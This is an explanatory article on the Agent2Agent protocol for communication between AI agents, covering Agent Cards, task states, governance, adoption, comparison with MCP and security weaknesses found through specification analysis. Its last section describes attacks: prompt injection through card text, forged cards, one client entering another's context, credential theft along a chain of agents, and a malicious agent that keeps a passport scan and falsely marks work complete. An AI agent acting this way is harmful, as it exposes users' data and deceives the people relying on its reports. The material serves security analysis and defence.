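# The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol for communication between AI agents

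## How two agents find each other and exchange a task

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets AI agents from different companies find each other, hand over tasks and return results. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, often by using tools such as a search engine or a booking database. Google announced A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 came out in March 2026. The protocol is now part of the Agentic AI Foundation, as is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open protocol for connecting an AI application to tools and data.

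Companies build their agents with different software frameworks, programming languages and interfaces. *Understanding A2A*, by a Google staff member, laxmih, describes this mismatch as the obstacle to collaboration between agents. Without a common protocol, developers must write integration code for each pair of agents they want to connect. If ten travel companies each want their assistant to deal with ten hotel chains, developers have to write and maintain a hundred connections, whereas with a shared protocol each of the twenty companies implements it once.

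*Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes two roles for agents. The client agent looks for help and delegates a task, and the remote agent carries it out. Some sources call the client agent the host or orchestrator, and the remote agent the A2A server. One program can play both roles, taking a task from one agent and passing part of it to another.

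Google and its partners worked from five design principles. Agents should cooperate in free-form language and other natural formats, even when they share no memory or tools. The protocol should reuse existing web standards, be secure by default, support jobs that last hours or days, and carry audio and video as well as text. Version 1.0 turns the point about memory and tools into a rule called opaque execution, under which a remote agent need not reveal its reasoning, memory or tools. For example, a hotel company can take bookings from a stranger's agent without exposing its pricing system, but the stranger's agent cannot check how the hotel's agent arrived at an answer.

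For example, a traveller might tell a travel assistant to book a room in Lisbon. The assistant is the client agent, and the remote agent belongs to a hotel company.

### Finding and reading the Agent Card

The assistant starts with the hotel's Agent Card, a file that lists a remote agent's name, skills, addresses and login requirements in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every remote agent to make a card available. A client can get the card from the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the company's domain, from a registry of agents, or from an address that a developer configured in advance. The fixed path works only if the client already knows the domain.

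A shortened card for the invented hotel could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Hotel Booking Agent",
  "description": "Finds and books rooms in the company's hotels.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://hotel.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
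  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerToken": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "partnerToken": { "list": [] } } }
  ],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-room",
      "name": "Book a room",
      "description": "Books a room and sends a confirmation.",
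      "tags": ["hotel", "booking"]
    }
  ]
}
```

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts fourteen top-level fields in the version 1.0 card. Eight are compulsory, and these are all the fields in the hotel's card above except the two security fields, which are optional. The other four optional fields hold the provider's name, a link to documentation, a link to an icon, and signatures.

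Each entry under `skills` describes one kind of work the agent offers. It must have an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, and it may include sample requests. These fields are free text, and a client agent's language model reads them when choosing an agent for a task. An attacker could therefore use the card for prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions.

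The `supportedInterfaces` list gives the remote agent's addresses in its order of preference, and the client uses the first one whose technology it supports. A2A has three standard transport options, called bindings. JSON-RPC is a convention for calling a named function on another computer by sending it JSON. gRPC does a similar job with compact binary messages. HTTP+JSON uses ordinary web requests to paths such as `/message:send`. An agent that offers several bindings must provide the same operations through each, so the choice is a matter of engineering convenience. *A2A protocol*, a guide from the software vendor Tyk, lists JSON-RPC as the most commonly deployed. Developers can also define their own bindings.

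The remote agent uses the card's `capabilities` field to declare which optional features it supports. If a client requests an undeclared feature, the remote agent must return an error.

### Logging in

The hotel's card requires a bearer token, a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it. Bearer tokens are a form of HTTP authentication, which also covers usernames and passwords. HTTP authentication is one of five authentication schemes a card can declare. The others are API keys, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS. With OAuth 2.0, a separate service issues a token with limited permissions, and OpenID Connect adds proof of identity. With mutual TLS, both computers present cryptographic certificates.

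The protocol does not define how the client obtains its credential. The hotel company might issue a token to the travel company when the two sign a contract, and the assistant would then attach it to every request. The specification also requires encrypted connections in production and recommends that the client check the server's certificate. After authenticating, a client may be able to fetch an extended Agent Card that lists further skills. A hotel could put its corporate rates there to keep them out of public view.

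### Sending the request

The assistant now calls `SendMessage` to open the exchange. The message has an identifier, a role and one or more parts. Each part holds exactly one kind of content: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. Here the message needs only one text part, which requests a double room in Lisbon.

The hotel's agent can answer in two ways. If the question were whether the hotel has a pool, it could simply send a message back. For a booking it opens a task, a unit of delegated work with its own identifier and a defined series of states. The remote agent always creates the identifier. There are eight states, whose full names begin with `TASK_STATE_`:

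| State | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | Active |
| WORKING | The remote agent is processing it | Active |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The remote agent needs more information | Paused |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | The remote agent needs an authorisation | Paused |
| COMPLETED | The task has finished successfully | Terminal |
| FAILED | The task has ended with an error | Terminal |
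| CANCELED | The task has stopped before completion | Terminal |
| REJECTED | The remote agent has decided not to do the task | Terminal |

A ninth value, UNSPECIFIED, covers an unknown state. A task in a terminal state accepts no further messages. A client can request a stop through `CancelTask`, but the request may fail because the work may already have finished.

The traveller's request has no dates in it. The hotel's agent therefore moves the task to INPUT_REQUIRED and attaches a message that asks for them. The assistant gets the dates from the traveller and calls `SendMessage` again, this time with the `taskId`, so that the hotel's agent can match the answer to the open booking. The full sequence of states is:

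```text
SUBMITTED → WORKING → INPUT_REQUIRED → WORKING → COMPLETED
```

A remote agent uses AUTH_REQUIRED when it lacks permission to continue a task. Suppose the hotel's agent needs the traveller's approval before it charges a card. It pauses the task and explains what it needs, and the assistant can seek the approval, negotiate or refuse. By default, the agent that needs the credential should receive it directly, over a secure channel such as HTTPS, rather than inside A2A messages. This is because an assistant that is itself working for another agent can pause its own task and pass the request up to that agent, and a credential sent back through the messages would be exposed to every agent on the way. With direct delivery, however, the hotel's agent may resume work as soon as it has the approval, without waiting for another message from the assistant, so an assistant that is not watching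 the task can miss what happens next.

A conversation may contain several tasks, each covering one piece of work. A context, identified by a `contextId`, groups related tasks and messages. A completed task cannot be reopened, so if the traveller later wants a second room, the assistant sends a new message with the old `contextId` and no `taskId`. This starts a new task in the same conversation, and the assistant can list the earlier booking under `referenceTaskIds`. The hotel's agent may use the context to retrieve the conversation history for its language model. It may also delete old contexts, so a client cannot rely on them lasting.

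### Following the work and receiving the result

A client can learn of a task's progress in four ways. By default, `SendMessage` blocks, returning only when the task pauses or ends. An assistant that relied on this would see only two of the states in the sequence above, INPUT_REQUIRED after its first call and COMPLETED after its second. The specification is inconsistent about this default. Its description of `SendMessage` requires an immediate return, but its `returnImmediately` setting defaults to false. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the version 1 definitions, has the same default, so developers should expect the call to wait.

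With `returnImmediately` set to true, the client gets the task at once and has to track its progress separately. It can poll by calling `GetTask` at intervals, which is simple and works behind strict firewalls, but updates arrive late and some requests are wasted. It can also open a stream, over which the remote agent sends each change as it happens. `SendStreamingMessage` starts a task and streams its updates, while `SubscribeToTask` opens a stream for a task that is already running, for example after a dropped connection. Several clients can watch the same task, and each must receive the same events in the same order.

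The fourth way is a webhook, a web address at which the client receives notifications. This suits a hotel where staff confirm bookings the next morning, since neither side has to hold a connection open overnight. The remote agent must try to deliver each notification at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures. The client should be ready for duplicates. The remote agent should also refuse webhook addresses on private networks, because an attacker could otherwise use it to send requests to machines that are not open to the public.

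When the booking is complete, the remote agent returns the result as an artifact, which is a task output such as a document, an image or structured data. Here the artifact is a PDF confirmation, and the part that contains it gives a link, a filename and a media type. Results belong in artifacts, while messages are for instructions, questions and progress updates. A client must not rely on messages for critical information, because it may never receive some of them if it loses its connection, and the remote agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history.

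### What A2A leaves to others

In the exchange above, the assistant already knew which hotel company to contact. A2A offers little help with finding out which agents exist. Registries are one of the recognised ways to get an agent's card, but the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* guide acknowledged in 2025 that the protocol had no standard interface for them, and a later version, *Agent Discovery in A2A*, does not describe one either. A client that works with one company's registry may therefore need new code to work with another's.

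Authentication is optional, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out. A server must check each request against the login requirements it has declared, but the card fields for declaring them can stay empty, and an agent that declares none can accept requests from anyone. The operator also sets the permissions. The hotel must ensure that one customer's assistant cannot list another customer's bookings, but it chooses how.

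A2A has no identity system of its own, so clients and servers identify each other through existing web standards, using the certificates behind encrypted connections and the credentials in request headers. The `role` field in a message shows only whether the message went from client to server or from server to client.

An Agent Card can carry a cryptographic signature that shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since, though not that its description is true. To sign a card, the publisher removes its `signatures` field, drops default values that the rules exclude, and converts the rest to a standard form with a fixed order of fields and no spare spaces. Without this conversion, two JSON files with the same content could differ byte for byte, and the signature check would fail. The publisher then signs the result with a private key, using the existing JSON Web Signature format.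 The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the matching public key, which it finds through a key identifier and a web address in the signature's header, or in its own store of trusted keys. Signing is optional, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card.

### What changed in version 1.0

Version 1.0 of the protocol was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (2026), which warns that nearly all guides from 2025, including Ghumare's own, now have the wrong field names. Version 0.3 had already changed the card's path from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json` in July 2025. Version 1.0 then replaced the card's single `url` with the `supportedInterfaces` list, renamed `message/send` to `SendMessage`, and removed the `kind` label that marked each part's type.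 *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists the same eight task states as 0.3 with new spellings, such as `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` for `input-required`. The release also clarified how to put a card into standard form before signing. These changes break older clients, but an agent can list both versions in its card, and a server must treat a request with no version number as 0.3. Only the first two numbers of a version count for compatibility, so a patch release such as 1.0.1 would not require new negotiation between agents. The project's JavaScript toolkit reached general availability for 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the freeze, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* migration guide.

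## Who backs and uses A2A, and how it relates to MCP

### From Google to the Agentic AI Foundation

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners, two weeks after the first commit to the protocol's code repository, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026). Cloud Wars lists partners including software companies such as Atlassian, PayPal, Salesforce, SAP and Workday, and consultancies and accounting firms such as Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG and McKinsey.

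Google controlled the A2A specification until 23 June 2025, when it handed it, along with the software development kits (SDKs) and developer tools, to a new project at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists the founding members as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. The Linux Foundation (2025) reported more than 100 supporting companies.

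The transfer gave technical control to a steering committee. The Agent2Agent project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, as it stood in March 2026, gives the committee eight seats, one for each founding member and one for IBM. Each company appoints one employee, who has one vote. Half the members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies could pass a decision at a meeting of four. Without a meeting, a decision needs five votes. Google therefore cannot change the specification alone, but all eight voters represent large technology vendors. The committee is supposed to settle on a permanent composition 18 months after the project began, in December 2026, unless it picks another date.

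IBM got its committee seat by merging a competing protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), into A2A. IBM Research had launched ACP in March 2025 to power BeeAI, its open-source agent platform, and donated both to the Linux Foundation that month. Blair and Segal (2025) announced the merger on 29 August 2025 in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*. ACP's developers would wind down their work on it and contribute to A2A, and Blair would represent IBM on the committee. ACP's code repository (i-am-bee, *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*) had become read-only on 27 August, and BeeAI now uses A2A.

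The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) announced the second move on 17 August 2026. This move changed less than the first because the Linux Foundation also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A had been protected against control by a single vendor since June 2025, although A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the second move as providing that protection. Neither announcement mentions a change to the steering committee.

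The move brought A2A into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company had a seat on A2A's committee in March 2026.

### Statements of support, products and production use

The most widely repeated adoption figure, over 150 organizations, comes from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), published on the protocol's first anniversary. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) gave a figure of over 100 technology companies. The larger figure may include consultancies and other supporters outside the technology industry, but neither source defines support. The Agentic AI Foundation repeated the figure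 of "over 150" in August.

A company can become a supporter of A2A by making a public statement, so a count of supporters does not distinguish companies that have only done that from those that have built the protocol into their products. AWS welcomed the project in June 2025 and said it intended to contribute. By April 2026 it had built A2A into Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, a service that hosts customers' agents.

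Several large vendors have reached the second stage. Google Cloud lets developers build and host A2A agents, and Microsoft has added the protocol to Azure AI Foundry and Copilot Studio, its platforms for building agents. A2A Protocol also lists the business software makers ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP as using A2A to connect workflows across their products. Popular frameworks for writing agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Pydantic AI and AG2, support it too. Customers of these vendors can use A2A without building it from scratch, but a list of products doesn't show how many do.

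There is less evidence of production use. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation reported deployments in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but it named no customers. In August the Agentic AI Foundation reported that Huawei had made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps. Celia can give an app's agent a long-running job, control the app's screen through it, or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is also connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. These platforms are very large, but the announcement gives no figures for users, apps or completed tasks.

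Download counts provide a rough check on A2A's adoption from outside the project. In August 2026, veda.ng compared 30-day downloads of the two protocols' Python SDKs and found about 14 million for A2A and 328 million for MCP, a ratio of roughly 1 to 23. Both figures overstate the number of developers because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and other companies' agent software installs MCP's SDK automatically. The JavaScript comparison, 803 downloads for A2A and 198 million for MCP, is much weaker because veda.ng counted a package called `a2a`, and developers may be installing A2A under another name.

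The same audit checked 28 large consumer and business websites for Agent Cards at the fixed path and found none. Between 12 and 14 of the sites had an `llms.txt` file, which provides instructions for language models on how to read a site. That file is easy to publish, whereas an Agent Card commits a company to running an agent that outsiders can contact. The result suggests that large companies were not yet offering agents to outsiders at the standard address. It is weak evidence about private use, because a crawl of public websites cannot detect agents inside a company's network and would probably miss those on Huawei's phones.

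The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* project page lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations, a broad base for a protocol less than two years old. It also lists 6,198 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub, down 70% on the previous year. The Linux Foundation had already reported more than 22,000 stars in April, so the lower number probably covers only those gained in the past year. If so, A2A is attracting new attention more slowly than it did at launch.

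According to an image caption in Rijo's November 2026 explainer on PPC Land, an advertising news site, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. This figure is far less favourable than the project's own claims, but it is too vague to count against them because the caption does not name the firms or define "use".

### Eon's experience in production

Eon, a cloud data company, has given a much more detailed account of using A2A. In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes Eon's assistant, Buzz, which answers questions in plain language using a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. The foundation also hosts A2A, but Schifter is frank about the protocol's gaps.

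Buzz has a root agent that chooses a specialist agent, passes it the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run within the same service, where ordinary function calls are enough to connect them. Three had to run elsewhere:

- A triage agent holds credentials for production systems, which Buzz should not have.
- The "Eon agent" manages the definitions of a customer's tables and business measures, and Eon updates it on a separate schedule.
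- A customer may want to add an agent that its own staff built, with code that Eon will never see.

Eon could have written its own interfaces for the first two, although it would have had to build and maintain login, retries, streaming and task tracking for each. This would not have worked for the customer's agent, because Eon and the customer needed a contract that neither had written specially for the other, and A2A provided one.

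The Agent Card proved the most useful part. A customer's administrator enters an address and credentials, and Buzz fetches the card and turns it into a tool that the root agent's language model can choose. Buzz can then send the next question to the new agent without new code from Eon. Eon added a setting that controls whether the root agent may pick an agent by itself or only when a user names it. It also checks every address it receives to keep Buzz away from machines on private networks. Eon was still using version 0.3 of the protocol five months after the release of 1.0.

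A2A had no standard field for the identity of the person asking. Eon needs that identity because teams and regions can define a term such as "active customer" differently, and because answers must be consistent with each person's role. Eon's engineers put the user's identity in the context identifier, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent extracts it and reads the data catalogue with that user's access token.

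This works because Eon runs the agents at both ends. Under version 1.0, clients should not supply their own context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them. A customer's agent might not understand Eon's format, so the workaround is least dependable between agents run by different organizations, which is the situation A2A was created to handle.

The biggest gap was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. If Buzz reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague cannot check that number without knowing how the agent produced it, and A2A does not carry enough of this information. Eon wrote an extension that attaches structured data about the answer's context to the text. Schifter mentions three other problems that appeared in production, but concludes that Eon would choose A2A again.

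### How A2A differs from MCP

Anthropic introduced MCP on 25 November 2024, more than four months before Google announced A2A, and donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Everything-PR's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives these dates and cites Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level.

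With MCP, an AI application asks a server which operations it offers, calls one and receives a structured answer, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining MCP*, describes. The server might search a database or read a calendar. A2A connects the application to another agent, which plans the work itself. The two protocols therefore make different assumptions about the other side:

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
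| Trust | The host application controls the connection and the security boundary around it | The remote agent is independent and controls how it does the work |
| State | Since July 2026, each request contains everything the server needs to process it | The remote agent tracks a task, which can pause for more information |
| Visibility | The caller sees a description of each tool's input and output | The client sees messages, progress and artifacts, but the remote agent may hide its reasoning and tools |

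Before the July release, some MCP servers had to store information from earlier requests, so operators had to send a client's later requests to the same machine or share that information among all their machines. Now any available machine can handle an MCP request, but A2A operators still have to keep a record of each open task.

The protocols also handle credentials differently. According to CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese article on managing large numbers of agents, MCP ties each access token to one server and forbids that server from forwarding it to others. In A2A, the client obtains credentials outside the protocol. Kevin Paige, chief information security officer of C1.ai, says in the article that neither protocol determines who has permission to make a call.

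Eon uses both protocols heavily and chooses between them based on who decides what the answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data, and the caller interprets them. Over A2A, the Eon agent decides which tables to combine and how to define the measure, then returns a finished answer. This saves the caller work but makes a wrong definition harder for the caller to spot, which is why provenance mattered so much to Eon.

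Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a job that needs both protocols. A restaurant is running out of an ingredient:

1. The restaurant's manager agent reads the inventory system through MCP.
2. It contacts suppliers' agents through A2A and asks for prices and delivery times.
3. A supplier's agent finds that the ingredient is unavailable and suggests a substitute.
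4. The manager agent chooses a supplier and places the order.

The payment can use the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an extension that adds verifiable proof that the buyer authorised the purchase. More than 60 organisations in payments and financial services supported AP2 by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation.

### Whether agents need a separate protocol

The Linux Foundation and Google call A2A and MCP complementary. The restaurant example fits that description, but the boundary between the two protocols is less clear in practice. A developer can wrap a remote agent as an MCP tool that accepts a request in plain language and returns the agent's answer. The calling application can use the answer without any indication that another language model produced it. Jones and Blount accept this arrangement for simple A2A skills.

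In other systems, the roles of A2A and MCP already overlap. Buzz's root agent treats each remote agent as a tool, even though A2A carries the request. *One Agent, Every Channel* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Framework puts A2A and MCP in one integration layer, so other agents can contact an agent directly or another system can use it as a tool. According to Rijo, the reference agents of IAB Tech Lab, an advertising industry standards body, use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversational queries. MCP has also gained support for long-running work, which removes part of A2A's original advantage.

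The case for A2A is stronger when two agents need to negotiate. The supplier's agent in the restaurant example can pause its task, propose a substitute and wait for a decision. The protocol defines what the pause means, so both agents can interpret it. A tool that takes one input and returns one output has no built-in way to handle this exchange. Developers could add their own convention for it, but they would again have to write custom code for each pair of companies.

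The choice between MCP and A2A also depends on ownership. Rao Surapaneni of Google Cloud told The Information that MCP works well for a single developer or department with full access to the data and tools, and that A2A is for work that crosses such boundaries. Eon's experience supports this distinction and shows how small the need for A2A can be within one system. About twenty of Buzz's specialists needed only function calls, two more could have used custom interfaces, and only the customers' own agents required a shared standard.

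The value of A2A therefore depends on how many companies open their agents to outsiders, and they have reasons to hesitate. According to veda.ng, a public agent gives attackers another target, and a company may want to keep customers inside its own assistant rather than let a rival's assistant call its agent. A team whose agents all run on its own systems can reasonably begin with function calls and MCP. It may be able to add A2A later without rebuilding its agents. Blair and Segal explain that BeeAI, for example, has an adapter that makes existing agents compatible with the protocol.

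## Weaknesses found by analysing the specification

A company that opens its agent to outsiders relies on the protocol's rules, as well as its own code, for security. Researchers can study those rules without testing a running system, by asking whether an attacker could abuse agents that follow them all. If so, every correct implementation has the weakness unless its developers add a protection that the rules do not require. Such a study cannot show how often attackers exploit a weakness or how many companies have already added their own protection against it.

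### The first threat models

The earliest work listed what might go wrong. In *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025) used MAESTRO, a seven-layer framework for finding risks in systems of AI agents, to analyse the protocol. In one of their scenarios, an attacker puts a forged Agent Card on a lookalike domain, and the client sends its tasks, including any private data, to the attacker's server. In another, the attacker captures a valid request and sends it again, which could make a hotel book the same room twice.

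Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) found in *Improving Google A2A Protocol* that A2A had no special safeguards for payment credentials or identity documents beyond token expiry, even though agents that book flights and hotels pass payment tokens to each other. They also noted that stricter checks make exchanges slower and more complex.

### From the specification to a list of attacks

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined version 1.0 far more systematically. Its attacker is a logged-in participant who breaks no rule. It assumes that everyone follows the specification's recommendations as well as its requirements, and that everyone turns on optional safeguards such as signed cards. It counts a weakness only if no rule prevents the attack and the attack defeats a security goal stated in the specification.

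Language models did most of the analysis, with human checks between stages. They first turned the specification into 929 formal statements, of which 283 described a change from one state to another. From these they built a finite-state machine, a map of the 37 states an exchange can be in and the 76 transitions between them. A model then searched the map for missing checks and tried to refute each attack it found. An attack counted only if it followed the map and broke no rule, and if the missing protection appeared nowhere in the specification.

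Five runs produced 17 candidates, and the automated check discarded one. The first three authors reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, rejected 4 because existing rules would stop the attack, and found 1 duplicate. Without the duplicate, 11 of 15 candidates were real, which gives the reported precision. The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real weaknesses that a method finds:

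```text
precision = 11 / (11 + 4) = 73.3%
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 84.6%
therefore recall = 100%
```

Lotfi and colleagues never state this recall, and they had no independent list of A2A's weaknesses to measure it against. The figure can only mean that the automated check rejected no candidate they thought was real. It leaves out any weakness that never became a candidate, and there may be at least one. In March 2026, amit-raut's *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, a proposed change to A2A's Python toolkit, reported a problem that is not among the eleven, in which a client would send requests to whatever address a card gave, even that of a private machine on the client's own network.

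A2ABreak was also tested on 14 other protocols for which researchers had already drawn reference maps. It recovered 104 of the 108 states but only 210 of the 297 transitions. If its map of A2A has similar gaps, it would miss some attacks. The map still seems to help, because Claude Opus 4.6, given only the specification, proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the same checks. A full run of the method cost about $41, so the project could afford to repeat it for every new version.

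### The eleven weaknesses

The confirmed weaknesses occur in four of the six stages of an exchange. None occur in the login stage or at the end of a task.

| Stage | Weakness | At risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills on a card | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Discovery | The rules leave a gap over which signing keys to trust | Confidentiality |
| Initiation | A client can enter another client's context | Confidentiality, integrity |
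| Task execution | An open stream can keep sending updates after a client has lost access | Confidentiality |
| Task execution | Nothing guarantees that the pieces of an artifact arrive intact | Integrity |
| Task execution | A task can change between a permission check and the action that follows | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Task execution | Nobody verifies a webhook address | Availability, confidentiality |
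| Interruption | An authorisation can stretch beyond its purpose | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Interruption | The original user's identity disappears along a chain of agents | Confidentiality |
| Interruption | Agents that delegate in a circle can wait for each other forever | Availability |
| Interruption | A paused task has no time limit | Availability |

These weaknesses vary in severity. A developer can add a time limit in an afternoon. The webhook weakness is also limited, because the specification already recommends that agents refuse private addresses, which presumably leaves only webhooks that point at somebody else's public server. Lotfi and colleagues consider the context and identity weaknesses the most severe.

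### Entering another client's context

A context can hold a customer's preferences, earlier approvals and business data. A task belongs to the client that created it, but a context has no owner in the protocol. Suppose two travel companies use the same hotel agent:

1. The first company's assistant has a conversation with the hotel's agent, under a context identifier.
2. The second company's assistant logs in with its own valid credentials and sends a message with that `contextId` and no `taskId`.
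3. The hotel's agent checks that the context and task identifiers match. With no task identifier there is nothing to contradict, so it opens a new task in the first company's context.
4. The agent's answer draws on the first company's history. The intruder's message also joins that history and can distort later answers to the first company.

The proposed fix is for the server to record who created each context and reject everyone else unless the creator has agreed to share it.

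The attacker must know the identifier, which could leak through a log, for example. The agent must also store history under that identifier, which is optional. About six months before Lotfi and colleagues presented this weakness as new, amit-raut had confirmed it in version 0.3.25 of the Python toolkit and rated its severity 8.6 out of 10.

Whether the specification allows the attack is debatable. Lotfi and colleagues read its authorisation requirements as covering only tasks, but the text requires a check on every request and refers to "tasks and other resources", which could include contexts. However, each agent defines its own access boundaries, so a hotel that gave every logged-in client access to every context could still claim to comply.

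### Losing the traveller along a chain of agents

In A2A each agent knows only the identity of its immediate caller. Suppose the travel assistant hands the Lisbon trip to a booking agent that an attacker controls, and the booking agent uses an honest payment agent:

1. The traveller logs in to the assistant. The assistant contacts the booking agent with the travel company's credentials, so the traveller's verified identity goes no further.
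2. The booking agent contacts the payment agent with its own credentials. The payment agent sees only the booking agent.
3. The payment agent needs permission to charge the traveller's card and moves its task to AUTH_REQUIRED.
4. The booking agent pauses its own task in the same way, and so does the assistant. The traveller sees a request that seems to come from the assistant, and cannot use the protocol to check which agent made it or how many agents stand in between.
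5. The traveller obtains a credential from the bank, which has no information about the chain either. If the credential travels back through the booking agent, the attacker can keep a copy and use it for other charges.

The specification recommends delivering the credential directly, which would prevent the theft in the last step but would not help the traveller or the bank judge the request. Direct delivery also requires them to know which agent is asking, and here they would get that information through the attacker.

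Lotfi and colleagues propose sending a signed token with each authorisation request, naming the original user and every agent in the chain. Credentials would then work only for one recipient and only when used by the agent they were issued to. Most of the components needed for this already exist. In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) describes how OAuth token exchange, a web standard, can issue a new token at each step that keeps the user as the subject and adds the agent as the party acting for them. A payment agent could then accept only charges made for this traveller through this booking agent.

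### Skill claims and signed cards

An agent's publisher writes the skill descriptions on its Agent Card, so an attacker could publish an agent that claims to process visa applications. A travel assistant chooses the agent because of its description and sends it a passport scan. The agent keeps the scan, invents a confirmation and marks the task COMPLETED. None of these steps causes a protocol error, and because of opaque execution the assistant cannot inspect the agent to see whether it did any work.

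A signature on the card would not help, because it lets the client check only that the text has not changed since the publisher signed it, not whether the text is true. The check would catch an outsider who changed the address in an honest agent's card, but a dishonest publisher can sign a card that contains false claims.

A signature proves who published the card only if the client knows from a source other than the card that the public key belongs to the hotel company. If the client fetches the key from an address inside the card, an attacker can make a new pair of keys, sign a forged card and host the public key at the address it gives, and the check will succeed. This explains an apparent disagreement between two sources. Lotfi and colleagues write that signing authenticates identity, which is true only for a key the client already trusts, while Ghumare's second guide for the Agentic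 AI Foundation says signing fixes integrity and "does not fix identity".

Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party sign a time-limited statement linking a particular skill to a particular agent. Clients would keep their own lists of trusted certifiers and require such a statement before delegating sensitive work. Someone would have to test the agents and take responsibility for mistakes, and an agent that passed could still misbehave later.

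### What the machine-checked models established

Lotfi and colleagues also wrote formal models of these three attacks, using Alloy for the ones involving contexts and skills and TLA+ for the one involving the chain of agents. Both are languages for describing a system precisely enough that software can search its possible behaviour for a broken rule. The software found a violation in each model with A2A's existing protections, but the security property held once the proposed repair was added.

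This is good evidence that the attacks follow from the rules as modelled and that the repairs address the cause. But it depends on the translation of the specification's English into formal rules, which someone who reads the authorisation requirements more broadly would dispute. The repairs for the other eight weaknesses have not been formally modelled, and nobody has yet checked whether the repairs would break existing A2A software.

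### Whose job the controls are

Many of the protocol's supporters would call these gaps deliberate. The project's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* says that A2A avoids new security standards so that companies can keep using their existing systems and expertise. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, which credits a Google coordination team, also attributes the risks to how companies implement and use the protocol.

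kt's *A2A Protocol Auth, Taken Apart* gives three sound technical reasons for keeping identity out of A2A messages. First, anyone can type "admin" into a message, whereas a login service signs the token in the request header. Second, companies already have gateways that check headers. Third, if the message also identified the caller, it could contradict the header.

The argument largely works for contexts. When amit-raut proposed an ownership check, a contributor, mikeas1, replied that the authorisation model for a context is "entirely up to the agent developer", since the protocol does not tie a context to one user. A hotel needs no outside help to check on its own server whether a caller created a context, and a company whose staff share conversations can choose another rule. But developers forget to add these checks. Another project member, ishymko, agreed that the toolkit should not enforce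 ownership, but also corrected "a few bad patterns" in the project's sample code, which newcomers are likely to copy.

No company can fix the identity problem alone. The payment agent can recognise the traveller only if the assistant sends proof of identity, the booking agent passes it on, and the payment agent and the bank know how to verify it. Without an agreed place for this information, developers have chosen different ones. Eon put the user's identity in the context identifier, while Microsoft (2026) describes message metadata as the place for a user ID. An agent built to read the identity from one place will not find it in the other, and in either place the identity is not proof unless somebody signs it.

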